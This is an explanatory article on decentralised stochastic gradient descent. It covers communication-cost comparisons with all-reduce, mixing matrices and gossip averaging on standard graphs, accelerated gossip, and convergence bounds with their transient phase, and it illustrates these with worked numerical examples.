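# Decentralised stochastic gradient descent over communication graphs

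## What is decentralised SGD?

Decentralised stochastic gradient descent (D-SGD) is a method for training one machine-learning model on several computers with no central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own copy of the model and draws on its own training data. In every round, a node adjusts its copy to fit some of its data a little better, then averages the result with the copies on a few other nodes, called its neighbours. The communication graph has the nodes as its vertices and an edge between any two that exchange messages. No node computes the average over the whole network, but under suitable conditions the copies stay close together and the model improves much as it would under central control.

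### Training on many machines, and what it costs

Training a model means choosing its parameters, a long vector of numbers x, to make a loss function small. The loss measures how badly the model fits the data. Its gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from x, where η is the step size. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses an estimate from a small random sample, called a minibatch, which is noisy but correct on average.

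The simplest way to spread SGD over many processors is data parallelism. Every processor holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on different data. The processors then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies remain identical. Each gradient has one number per model parameter. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, gives the example of a small language model with 128 million parameters on eight graphics processors (GPUs). At two bytes per number, each GPU contributes a gradient of about 256 MB to every update.

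A parameter server can compute the average. This machine holds the authoritative copy of x, collects a gradient from every worker and sends back the result. In the example above, the server receives eight gradients, about 2 GB in total, for each update, and every added worker increases that total. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat also point out in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* that if the server fails, the whole network fails. If every node instead sends its gradient to every other node, no server is needed, but traffic increases because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes.

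The usual way to average vectors without a server is all-reduce, a collective operation that leaves every node with the exact average of all nodes' vectors. In the ring version, the n nodes form a circle and each splits its vector into n chunks. The chunks travel round the circle once to accumulate sums and a second time to distribute them. Each node sends slightly less than twice the size of the vector, however many nodes take part, but the process takes 2(n−1) successive steps.

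The table compares the time each option takes for one round of averaging among n nodes. It uses a simple model in which sending a message of s bytes takes a start-up time α plus β seconds per byte. Three of the rows follow *BlueFog* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software library for decentralised training. The row on recursive halving and doubling follows *SignMuon* (2026), a paper on distributed optimisers.

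| Method | Approximate time | What each node receives |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter server | nβs + nα | Exact average |
| Ring all-reduce | 2βs + 2nα | Exact average |
| All-reduce by recursive halving and doubling | 2βs + 2α log₂ n | Exact average |
| Averaging with neighbours | βs + α | Average over neighbours only |

Ying and colleagues' conclusion that global averaging slows down in proportion to n, the number of nodes, holds for the methods they compared but not for recursive halving and doubling, in which nodes pair up with partners at doubling distances. At 128 nodes, a ring needs 254 steps and the pairing scheme needs 14. Start-up latency still matters in large systems. *SHORTCUT* (2025), a paper on low-latency all-reduce, notes that the time spent moving bytes hardly changes with n, so latency takes up a larger share of the total as n grows.

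The βs in the last row of the table assumes that a node communicates with one neighbour per round, or that its links carry several messages at once. A node with two neighbours sends two full copies of its parameters, which comes to 512 MB in the eight-GPU example if parameters also take two bytes each. A ring all-reduce sends 448 MB. Neighbour averaging therefore doesn't necessarily send fewer bytes than a good all-reduce, but it reliably takes fewer steps, one instead of fourteen here.

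D-SGD also lets a node continue once it has messages from its neighbours, whereas an all-reduce cannot finish until the slowest participant has delivered its gradient. A persistent delay can still spread along the graph's edges from one round to the next. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance from the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed, and found that slow workers had delayed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%. Many of these delays came from splitting the model's layers unevenly between processors, which a different way of averaging gradients would not fix.

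### The objective and the update

D-SGD gives up the exact average but keeps the goal of data-parallel training. Write fᵢ(x) for the expected loss of parameters x on the data of node i. The nodes together try to minimise the average of their losses:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Let xᵢ be the current parameters of node i and gᵢ its stochastic gradient, computed at xᵢ from a minibatch of its own data. In one round every node replaces its parameters by

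xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ − η gⱼ)

Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026) analyse this form in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*. The bracket is an ordinary SGD step on node j. The sum is the averaging, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to what node j sends. These weights form the mixing matrix W, which is symmetric and whose rows and columns each sum to one. Between two different nodes, the weight is positive if an edge joins them and zero otherwise, so the sum runs over node i and its neighbours.

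Both sums matter. Because each row sums to one, a node's new parameters are a true weighted average. Because each column sums to one, every node's contribution counts equally in the network as a whole. Adding up the update over all nodes shows this. The weights on xⱼ − η gⱼ sum to one, and the network's mean x̄ therefore moves by

x̄ ← x̄ − (η/n) · Σⱼ gⱼ

This is almost the update of data-parallel SGD, except that each node evaluates its gradient at its own xⱼ instead of at shared parameters. If the losses are L-smooth, moving the parameters by some distance changes a gradient by at most L times that distance, so the error from using different parameters at each node depends on how far they are from their mean x̄. The usual measure is the consensus error, the mean squared distance of the nodes' parameters from x̄, and most of the theory of D-SGD is about keeping it small.

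If every node is connected to every other and every weight equals 1/n, each round averages the parameters exactly. All nodes then hold the same parameters after each round, and D-SGD becomes data-parallel SGD.

Some papers reverse the two halves of the round. D-PSGD, the method in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), averages the old parameters first and then subtracts the node's own gradient: xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ − η gᵢ. According to the paper, its analysis covers both orders. Averaging first lets a node communicate and compute at the same time, because the exchange of old parameters doesn't depend on the new gradient. If the exchange takes less time than the computation, it doesn't lengthen the round.

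### One round on three nodes

Suppose three nodes are connected in a line, so that node 2 is a neighbour of both the others but nodes 1 and 3 never communicate directly. The model has a single parameter, x. Node i has the loss ½(x − bᵢ)², where the local targets b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 0, 3 and 9. The gradient on node i is then x − bᵢ, and the average loss is minimised at the mean of the targets, x = 4.

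The Metropolis–Hastings rule is a common choice of weights, and *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) gives it as a standard example. If a node's degree d is its number of neighbours, the rule sets the weight between two neighbours to the smaller of their two values of 1/(d+1). Each node keeps the remaining weight for itself. Here each edge has weight 1/3, so node 2 keeps 1/3 and the end nodes keep 2/3 each.

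Let all three start at 10 with η = 0.1.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient | 10 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| After the local step | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| After averaging | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

Node 1, for instance, ends at ⅔ × 9.0 + ⅓ × 9.3 = 9.1. Averaging leaves the mean at 9.4, the value an all-reduce would have given every node, and reduces the consensus error from 0.14 to 0.06.

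In the second round, node 1 computes its gradient at 9.1 and node 3 at 9.7, and the three nodes' parameters become 8.38, 8.86 and 9.34. The mean has moved towards 4, but the gap between the end nodes has widened from 0.6 to 0.96, because each steps towards its own target and one exchange with node 2 removes only part of the difference. With the step size held at 0.1, the parameters eventually settle at 3.25, 4 and 4.75. A smaller step brings them closer together, and at η = 0.01 the end nodes settle within about 0.09 of 4. The mean converges to exactly 4 in this example because the three losses have the same curvature, but convergence to the right answer isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

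### Noise and heterogeneity

Two quantities describe how the gradients differ, and they recur in every result on D-SGD. The first is the gradient noise σ². It bounds the variance of a node's stochastic gradient around the node's own true gradient:

E‖gᵢ − ∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ²

The second is the data heterogeneity ζ², which bounds the mean squared difference between the nodes' true gradients and the gradient of the average loss:

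(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

A larger minibatch reduces noise, which comes from sampling, but it doesn't change heterogeneity, which comes from how the data are distributed across the nodes. The three-node example has no noise because each node used its exact gradient. Its heterogeneity, ζ², is (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14. If node 3 held two data points, 8 and 10, and picked one at random each round, its target would still be 9 on average and ζ² would still be 14, but its gradient would have a variance of 1.

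Lian and colleagues assume these bounds hold at every x, but Koloskova and colleagues show that for convex losses it is enough to bound both quantities at the minimum of f. They also warn about the older assumption that all stochastic gradients are smaller than some constant. That constant covers noise and heterogeneity together, so a theorem based on it gives the same guarantee whether the nodes hold similar or very different data.

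That difference separates the two main settings for D-SGD. In a datacentre, any machine can usually read any part of the dataset, so all nodes can sample from the same pool. Every fᵢ is then the same function, and ζ² = 0. An engineer can instead shuffle the data and split them among the nodes, which makes ζ² small but not exactly zero. Decentralisation is optional here because the machines could run an all-reduce, and engineers would choose D-SGD for its speed.

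In the other setting, each node collects its own data and keeps them locally. Nedić and colleagues give the example of a wireless sensor network for detecting avalanches. Two sensors can communicate only if they are within radio range, so the terrain largely determines the graph. Each sensor measures its own surroundings, so heterogeneity may be large. The comparison with all-reduce is also much less relevant here because distant sensors have no direct links.

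### Where the method came from

The update predates its use in deep learning by decades. Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986) studied processors that minimise a shared cost function asynchronously. When a processor receives messages, it takes a weighted average of its own vector and the incoming ones, then adds a step that is in a descent direction on average. They proved that these schemes converge much like centralised ones, provided that messages are frequent enough and not delayed too long. This resembles the datacentre setting because all the processors work on the same cost function.

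Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization*, studied the case in which each agent has its own convex function, unknown to the others, and the aim is to minimise the sum. The agents average their estimates with their neighbours' and then follow a subgradient, a substitute for the gradient that also works where a convex function has a corner. The links may change over time as long as they connect the agents often enough. The error bound contained a constant that grew exponentially with the number of agents. Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2008) reduced this growth to a polynomial in *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects*, which was published before the journal version of the work it improved on.

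In 2017 Lian and colleagues asked whether decentralised SGD could be faster than centralised SGD even where a central server was available. Until then researchers had mostly regarded decentralisation as a compromise for networks with no centre. They proved that with enough rounds D-SGD needs about as many gradient evaluations as centralised SGD to reach a given accuracy, and that adding nodes divides the work among them. Traffic at the busiest machine also falls from order n, with a parameter server, to the order of the largest number of neighbours any node has. This advantage is less clear-cut over all-reduce, which has no single busiest machine. Their experiments on up to 112 GPUs supported the theory.

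### How it differs from federated learning

Federated learning also leaves training data where they are, and descriptions of it often use the word "decentralised" to refer to the data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, define the field by a central server that coordinates the clients, and explicitly distinguish it from fully decentralised, peer-to-peer learning. In a typical system, the server picks a few dozen to a few thousand phones for each round from a population of millions or more, and a given phone may take part only once. A D-SGD node, by contrast, keeps its parameters from round to round and communicates with neighbours that it can address directly.

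Federated learning uses a star graph, with the server at the hub and the clients at the tips. Koloskova and colleagues' analysis of D-SGD covers the special case of federated averaging, in which clients take several SGD steps between exact averages. Much of the mathematics therefore carries over, but every client still depends on the server.

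## How does averaging with neighbours bring a network to agreement?

Without its gradient steps, D-SGD reduces to repeated averaging with neighbours, known as gossip averaging. It acts on each entry of the parameter vector separately, so it is enough to follow one number per node. If x(t) lists the n numbers after t rounds, the next round is

x(t+1) = W x(t)

The aim is for every node's number to approach x̄, the average of the starting values.

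### Preserving the average

As the previous section showed, averaging leaves the network's mean x̄ unchanged because the columns of W sum to one, so x̄ is the only value on which the nodes can agree. The rows also sum to one, so once the nodes agree, further averaging leaves their values unchanged.

The column condition is easy to overlook because nodes can agree without it. For example, three nodes in a line might start with values 0, 3 and 9, and each might repeatedly replace its value with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values. The end nodes then use weights of 1/2 and the middle node uses weights of 1/3. Every row sums to one, but the middle column sums to 4/3 and the outer two to 5/6. The nodes converge to 27/7, about 3.86, instead of the average of 4, because the middle node's starting value counts for 3/7 of the result and each end node's for 2/7. In D-SGD, such weights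 would give the middle node's data more influence. One-way links make the column condition harder to meet, so directed networks need other methods.

Xiao and Boyd (2004), in *Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging*, proved that averaging reaches x̄ from every starting point if and only if the rows and columns of W each sum to one and every eigenvalue except the leading 1 is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

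### How fast disagreement shrinks

An eigenvector of W is a pattern of values across the nodes that one round of averaging multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. A symmetric W has n such patterns, all at right angles to one another. One of them gives every node the same value and has eigenvalue 1. Call the others v₂, …, vₙ, each scaled to length one, and their eigenvalues λ₂, …, λₙ. The nodes' deviations from the average, e = x − x̄, sum to zero, so they contain none of the constant pattern:

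e = c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

One round multiplies each cₖ by λₖ. Because the patterns are at right angles, squared lengths add, and

‖We‖² = Σ λₖ²cₖ² ≤ ρ² Σ cₖ² = ρ²‖e‖²

where ρ is the largest of |λ₂|, …, |λₙ|. After t rounds, the squared disagreement is therefore at most ρ²ᵗ times its starting value. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2019), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication*, give the same proof for whole parameter vectors.

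The three-node example of D-SGD in the previous section used Metropolis–Hastings weights, which have eigenvalues 1, 2/3 and 0. Averaging shrinks the pattern (1, 0, −1) by a third and removes the pattern (1, −2, 1). After the first local step the nodes held 9.0, 9.3 and 9.9, which deviate from their mean by −0.4, −0.1 and 0.5. These deviations are −0.45 times the first pattern plus 0.05 times the second. One round of averaging left −0.3 times the first pattern, so the deviations became −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The consensus error fell from 0.14 to 0.06, just below the lemma's bound of 0.062.

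Papers state the speed of averaging in two ways. The spectral gap is δ = 1 − ρ, and the mixing parameter is p = 1 − ρ², the fraction of squared disagreement that one round is sure to remove. They are related by

p = δ(2 − δ)

so p is close to 2δ when the gap is small. Some papers call p the spectral gap, which can make two statements of the same result differ by a factor of two. In their unified theory of D-SGD, Koloskova and colleagues define p directly through the contraction: averaging must reduce the expected squared disagreement to at most 1 − p times its previous value. This definition also works when the weights change at random between rounds.

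The nodes need at most ln(1/ε)/ln(1/ρ) rounds to reduce the distance from agreement, ‖e‖, by a factor of 1/ε. When the gap δ is small, this is roughly ln(1/ε)/δ. Each further tenfold reduction takes the same number of rounds, and halving the gap doubles that number.

### A worked case: the ring

Suppose n nodes form a ring and each gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. The eigenvectors are waves around the ring. If node j holds cos(2πkj/n), its two neighbours' values add up to 2cos(2πk/n) times its own, so averaging multiplies the whole wave by

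λₖ = 1/3 + (2/3)cos(2πk/n), for k = 0, 1, …, n−1

*Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses the general form of this argument, which covers any mixing matrix whose rows are shifted copies of one another.

Short waves die out quickly. With an even number of nodes, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 has eigenvalue −1/3, so it loses two-thirds of its size in one round. The slowest wave to die out, k = 1, is high on one side of the ring and low on the other. Neighbours hold nearly equal values, so averaging changes little. For a ring of 8 nodes, ρ is 0.805, and cutting the distance from agreement a thousandfold takes 32 rounds. The same reduction takes 133 rounds for 16 nodes and about 5,250 for 100. The consensus error is a squared distance, so it falls a millionfold over the same rounds.

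For large n the gap is approximately 4π²/(3n²), or 13.2/n², so doubling the ring quadruples the number of rounds. The same scaling appears in a random walk that moves from node to node with the probabilities in W. The (i, j) entry of Wᵗ is the chance that a walker who starts at i is at j after t steps, and the nodes agree once the walker is about equally likely to be anywhere. A walker typically gets only about √t nodes away in t steps, so spreading over the whole ring takes on the order of n² steps.

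Gossip is thus a poor way to compute a precise average on a ring. Information can reach every node in a 100-node ring in 50 rounds, and a ring all-reduce computes the exact average in 198 steps, each carrying a hundredth of the vector. However, D-SGD usually averages once per gradient step and continues despite the remaining disagreement.

### Other standard graphs

In each of the four graphs in the table, every node has d neighbours and gives weight 1/(d+1) to itself and to each neighbour. In a hypercube, the nodes have binary labels, and two nodes are neighbours if their labels differ in exactly one digit. The torus is a square grid whose opposite sides are joined. The last three columns are for 64 nodes and a thousandfold reduction in the distance from agreement.

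| Graph | Neighbours per node | Spectral gap | Gap, 64 nodes | Rounds | Vectors each node sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | n−1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 63 |
| Hypercube | log₂ n | 2/(1 + log₂ n) | 0.286 | 21 | 126 |
| Torus | 4 | about 7.9/n | 0.117 | 56 | 224 |
| Ring | 2 | about 13.2/n² | 0.0032 | 2,149 | 4,298 |

The hypercube formula appears in Ying and colleagues' paper, and the orders of growth for the other three match those Koloskova and colleagues list for p. A sparse graph needs less communication per round, but if precise agreement is the only goal, it needs so many more rounds that the total communication is higher.

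A graph can have a short route between every pair of nodes and still have a small gap. In a star, any two nodes are at most two steps apart, but the Metropolis–Hastings rule gives each edge a weight of only 1/n because the hub has n−1 neighbours. Suppose one outer node is one unit above the average, another is one unit below, and the rest are at the average. Their effects on the hub cancel, and each of the two moves 1/n of the way towards the average per round. The gap is exactly 1/n. Nedić and colleagues give an upper bound of order n² on the averaging time of a star under a closely related rule, but a gap of 1/n means that the time grows only in proportion to n.

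Expanders are sparse graphs whose spectral gap stays above a fixed constant as n grows. Nedić and colleagues recommend them where engineers can choose the links. Other graphs, designed specifically for training, also achieve fast averaging with few messages.

### Choosing the weights

To apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule, neighbours i and j only need to exchange their degrees, dᵢ and dⱼ. Both then compute the same weight, 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), which makes W symmetric. Node i's edge weights add up to at most dᵢ/(dᵢ+1), so the weight on its own value is at least 1/(dᵢ+1).

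This self-weight prevents oscillation. Xiao and Boyd also describe a version without the added 1, in which the weight is 1/max(dᵢ, dⱼ). If two nodes are connected only to each other, this version makes them swap values forever. On a ring with an even number of nodes, a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 flips sign every round without shrinking. In both cases W has an eigenvalue of −1. This can happen only on bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. The "lazy" Metropolis rule halves these edge weights, so each node keeps at least half of its own value. This removes the oscillation on any graph, but it nearly doubles the number of rounds when slow, long-range patterns are the bottleneck.

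Xiao and Boyd also asked which weights average fastest on a given graph. For symmetric matrices, ρ is a convex function of the weights, and minimising it is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. On a random network of 50 nodes and 200 edges, the best weights lowered ρ from 0.949, under the degree-based rule, to 0.902. Reducing disagreement a thousandfold then takes 67 rounds instead of 132. Many of the best weights were negative, so a node subtracts part of a neighbour's value.

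Better weights help less on a ring. For 16 nodes, the best weight is about 0.48 for each neighbour, which reduces the number of rounds from 133 to 91, but the gap still shrinks as 1/n². Richards and Rebeschini (2019), in *Optimal Statistical Rates for Decentralised Non-Parametric Regression with Linear Speed-Up*, cite numerical evidence that better weights don't improve the order of growth on rings or grids. The solver also needs the whole graph, whereas the Metropolis–Hastings rule needs only local information.

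### Averaging in random pairs

So far all nodes have averaged in synchronised rounds. *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) analyses a method that works without this synchronisation. Each node has a clock that ticks at random times, on average once per unit of time. At each tick, the node contacts a randomly chosen neighbour, and both replace their values with the mean of the two.

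One exchange changes only two values, so no single exchange has to bring the whole network closer to agreement by a fixed fraction. The analysis therefore uses expectations. The matrix W for one exchange is a projection: repeating the exchange immediately has no effect, so W² = W. It follows that ‖We‖² = eᵀWe, and the expected squared disagreement after the exchange is

eᵀ E[W] e ≤ λ₂(E[W]) · ‖e‖²

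The mixing parameter per exchange is p = 1 − λ₂(E[W]), where λ₂(E[W]) is the second-largest eigenvalue of the average matrix E[W]. Boyd and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the averaging time that depend on this eigenvalue and differ only by a constant factor.

If each exchange uses one of the graph's m edges, chosen uniformly at random, then E[W] = I − L/(2m). L is the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and −1 for every edge. Its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity a, so

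p = a/(2m)

Koloskova and colleagues omit the 2 from this formula, but two nodes joined by one edge have a = 2 and agree exactly after one exchange, so p must be 1 in that case.

For a ring of 100 nodes, p is about 0.00002, and reducing the expected consensus error a millionfold takes about 700,000 exchanges. The synchronous method uses all 100 edges in each of 5,250 rounds, for a total of 525,000 exchanges. Random pairing uses about a third more exchanges here, but the nodes don't need common rounds. On a complete graph of 100 nodes, where p is 1/99, about 1,360 exchanges are enough.

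In a fixed, reliable network, nodes can compute a single average with far fewer messages than repeated averaging with neighbours takes. The survey *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (2010) points out that they can add up their values along a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every node without loops, and send the result back. For 100 nodes, this takes 198 messages.

If any node can reach any other, averaging in coordinated random pairs also works very well. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, draw a new random pairing of all the nodes for each round. When every pair averages fully, the expected squared disagreement roughly halves per round, however large the network is. With 64 nodes, a millionfold reduction takes 20 rounds, with each node sending one vector per round, compared with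 2,149 rounds on a fixed ring. However, the nodes must all agree on each pairing, so they cannot act on independent clocks as they do in Boyd and colleagues' scheme.

### Accelerated gossip

Plain gossip uses only the latest values. Accelerated gossip also keeps the previous ones and continues in the direction in which the values have been moving. A common form, which Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2018), in *Accelerated Gossip in Networks of Given Dimension using Jacobi Polynomial Iterations*, call shift-register gossip, begins with one ordinary round and then uses

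x(t+1) = W x(t) + (ω − 1) · (W x(t) − x(t−1))

The constant ω lies between 1 and 2. At ω = 1 the update is plain gossip, and a larger value adds momentum. The update preserves the sum over nodes because x(t) and x(t−1) have equal sums.

A good choice is ω = 2/(1 + √p). The momentum then makes the slow patterns shrink faster and the fast ones more slowly, until all of them shrink at about the same rate. The distance from agreement after t rounds is at most

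(1 + t√p) · (ρ/(1 + √p))ᵗ

times its starting value. For a small gap, the factor per round is about 1 − √p, whereas plain gossip has 1 − p/2. The number of rounds thus grows with the square root of the inverse gap instead of the inverse gap itself. On the ring, a thousandfold cut falls from 133 rounds to 29 for 16 nodes, and from about 5,250 to 180 for 100 nodes.

*Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) explains the gain by treating gossip as optimisation. The quantity ½xᵀ(I − W)x measures disagreement, and its gradient is (I − W)x. A gradient step of size one turns x into Wx, so plain gossip is gradient descent on disagreement. Applying Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard form of momentum, to the same quantity gives the square-root dependence and preserves the average exactly.

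Another explanation uses polynomials. Any fixed way of combining the values from successive rounds produces P(W)x(0), where P is a polynomial of degree at most t with P(1) = 1. Plain gossip uses P(λ) = λᵗ, which is needlessly small for eigenvalues near zero and too large for those near ρ. The ideal polynomial is uniformly small from −ρ to ρ, as rescaled Chebyshev polynomials are. They also follow a recursion that uses only the last two terms, so a node doesn't have to store its whole history. *Optimal algorithms for smooth and strongly convex distributed optimization in networks* (2017) uses them to group exchanges into bundles. A bundle of about 1/√γ exchanges, where γ is that paper's normalised version of the gap, has the effect of one exchange on a graph with a gap of at least 1/4.

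Information travels at most one edge per round, whichever polynomial is used, so precise agreement takes at least as many rounds as the graph's diameter, the largest number of edges separating two nodes. Berthier and colleagues note that on lines and two-dimensional grids, plain gossip needs on the order of the diameter squared rounds, while accelerated methods need close to the diameter.

To set ω, the nodes need p or a good estimate of it. Nedić and colleagues describe a method that needs only an upper bound U on the number of nodes. It adds momentum to the lazy Metropolis rule, and if U is reasonably accurate, the number of rounds grows only linearly with n on any connected graph with two-way links. However, the constants are large. With U = 100, the theorem guarantees a thousandfold cut after about 13,000 rounds, which is more than plain gossip needs on a 100-node ring. The guaranteed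 number of rounds is lower than plain gossip's on a ring only above about 250 nodes.

Momentum can also slow agreement early on. In simulations by Berthier and colleagues on grids and random networks, plain gossip did better than shift-register gossip in the first rounds but worse later. Their method changes its coefficients from round to round and requires only the dimension of the network, such as two for a flat grid. It did better in the early and middle rounds, but because it doesn't use the spectral gap, it lacked shift-register gossip's fast convergence at the end.

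Acceleration can also work between gradient steps. Cagnasso and colleagues add momentum to the exchanges in a method for training language models and analyse the case where all nodes draw on the same data. Their theorem sets an upper limit on the step size for applying the nodes' local updates. Without momentum, this limit shrinks in proportion to the gap, but with momentum it shrinks only in proportion to the gap's square root.

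## How fast does decentralised SGD converge, and where does the graph enter?

D-SGD averages only once per gradient step, so the nodes never fully agree. A convergence proof has to show that the remaining disagreement has little effect. Koloskova and colleagues track the loss at the nodes' mean x̄ and the consensus error Ξ from round to round. The graph affects the loss only through Ξ.

### Assumptions

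Takezawa and colleagues restate the 2020 result for a fixed graph. They assume that every local loss fᵢ is L-smooth, that heterogeneity is at most ζ² at every x, and that the mixing matrix W has a mixing parameter p above zero. All nodes start from the same parameters and draw their samples independently, and each stochastic gradient is correct on average with variance at most σ². Koloskova and colleagues make weaker assumptions, which let noise and heterogeneity grow with the size of the gradient and let W change between rounds.

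Neural network losses aren't convex, and in general no gradient method is guaranteed to find their minimum. The theorem therefore bounds the squared length of the gradient of f at x̄, averaged over T rounds. A small value means that f was nearly flat at x̄ for most of the run. F₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the minimum.

### The descent inequality

The mean moves by −(η/n) Σⱼ gⱼ per round. For an L-smooth function, the loss after a step differs from the straight-line prediction by at most L/2 times the squared length of the step. Taking expected values gives, for η up to 1/(4L),

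E f(x̄ₜ₊₁) ≤ f(x̄ₜ) − (η/4)‖∇f(x̄ₜ)‖² + ηL²Ξₜ + Lη²σ²/n

The term with the gradient of f is the progress made in the round. The term with Ξₜ arises because the nodes compute their gradients at different points. By L-smoothness, the squared error in the network's average gradient is at most L²Ξₜ. The term with σ² comes from sampling. The nodes' random errors are independent and partly cancel, so their average has variance σ²/n.

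### The recursion for consensus error

A local step adds new disagreement, and the averaging that follows shrinks old and new disagreement together. Koloskova and colleagues' lemma covers changing graphs and several local steps. For a fixed graph and η up to p/(5L), the same argument gives the simpler recursion

Ξₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − p/4)Ξₜ + (1 − p)η²(σ² + 6ζ²/p)

The nodes start together, so Ξ begins at zero and can't rise above the level at which shrinkage balances growth:

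Ξ ≤ 4(1 − p)η²(σ²/p + 6ζ²/p²)

Noise is divided by p and heterogeneity by p² because they build up differently. Averaging takes about 1/p rounds to remove most of a disagreement. Noise points in a new random direction every round, so the squared displacements add up, and their sum over those rounds is proportional to 1/p. Heterogeneity pushes a node the same way every round, so the displacements themselves add up to a total proportional to 1/p, and squaring it gives 1/p².

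The three-node example from earlier, which has heterogeneity but no noise, shows the dependence on η². Its consensus error settles at 0.375 when η = 0.1 and at about 0.005 when η = 0.01. For η = 0.1, the inequality gives an upper bound of 4.84, about 13 times the actual error, so the bound is loose even in this small case.

The factor 1 − p appears because the nodes average the new gradients as well as the old parameters. In D-PSGD, the nodes average their parameters before applying the new gradients, so the factor does not appear, and their parameters differ after each round even on a complete graph.

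### The choice of step size

Adding up the descent inequality over T rounds cancels the intermediate losses, and the total decrease can't exceed F₀. With the bound on Ξ inserted, and constant factors dropped, the average squared gradient is at most

F₀/(ηT) + ηLσ²/n + η²L²(1 − p)(σ²/p + ζ²/p²)

A larger step makes the first of these smaller and the other two larger. The proof takes the largest η that keeps both under control and stays below a cap of order p/L, which the recursion needs. The result is the bound of Koloskova and colleagues:

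√(Lσ²F₀/(nT)) + ((σ²/p + ζ²/p²)(1 − p)L²F₀²/T²)^(1/3) + LF₀/(pT)

The square-root term is the rate of data-parallel SGD with n gradients per round, and it does not depend on p. Averaging preserves x̄ on any graph, so the nodes' noise cancels in x̄ as well as it would with an all-reduce. Disagreement between nodes can still bias the gradients, but it adds error proportional to η², while noise adds error proportional to η. Over a long run, the best step size η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the error from disagreement vanishes faster.

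The cube-root term is the added error from incomplete averaging between nodes. It falls as T to the power −2/3 and is zero on a complete graph, where p = 1. The last term comes from the cap on the step size. On a complete graph, this last term is LF₀/T, the rate of gradient descent without noise. On a 16-node ring with weights of 1/3, p is 0.099, so it is about ten times as large.

### Linear speedup and the transient phase

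When the square-root term dominates, reaching an average squared gradient of ε takes about Lσ²F₀/(nε²) rounds. Doubling the number of nodes then halves the number of rounds and leaves the total number of gradients unchanged, which is called linear speedup. Earlier analyses of decentralised stochastic methods for convex problems, which Lian and colleagues cite, gave a total computation of order n/ε². Under those bounds, total work grew in proportion to the number of nodes, and adding nodes saved no rounds.

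The transient phase is the stretch of rounds before the square-root term takes over. For identical data, ζ² = 0, and the cube-root term drops below it when

(σ²(1 − p)L²F₀²/(pT²))^(1/3) ≤ (Lσ²F₀/(nT))^(1/2)

Raising both sides to the sixth power and solving for T gives

T ≥ n³ · ((1 − p)/p)² · LF₀/σ²

The last term of the bound requires only T ≥ (n/p²) · LF₀/σ², which is a lower threshold when n(1 − p) > 1.

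For the ring with weights of 1/3, the transient phase lasts about 1,730 rounds for 8 nodes and 340,000 for 16, in units of LF₀/σ². On large rings p shrinks as 1/n², so the phase grows as n⁷. Until the phase ends, the dominant term depends on n only through p, so adding nodes to a ring makes the bound worse. Less noise also lengthens the phase. A minibatch four times as large cuts σ² to a quarter and makes the phase four times as long. Differences between the nodes' data lengthen it further. If ζ² equals σ², the same calculation for the heterogeneity part gives n³(1 − p)²/p⁴, or about 13,900 for 8 nodes and 35 million for 16.

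These figures mark where two terms of an upper bound cross, and both terms have unknown constants, so the figures don't predict how long a real run takes to show linear speedup. Because the calculation takes a sixth power, doubling the constant on the cube-root term multiplies the answer by 64. The bound also uses the slowest decay rate for every pattern of disagreement. Takezawa and colleagues remove this simplification with a bound that uses all the eigenvalues of W.

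### Strongly convex losses

A strongly convex function curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction, so it has a single minimum and the proof can follow the distance to it. Here σ² and ζ² refer only to that minimum, and r₀ is the squared distance to it from the start. Up to logarithmic factors, a weighted average of the excess loss at x̄ is at most

σ²/(nμT) + (σ²/p + ζ²/p²)(1 − p)L/(μ²T²) + (Lr₀/p) · exp(−μpT/L)

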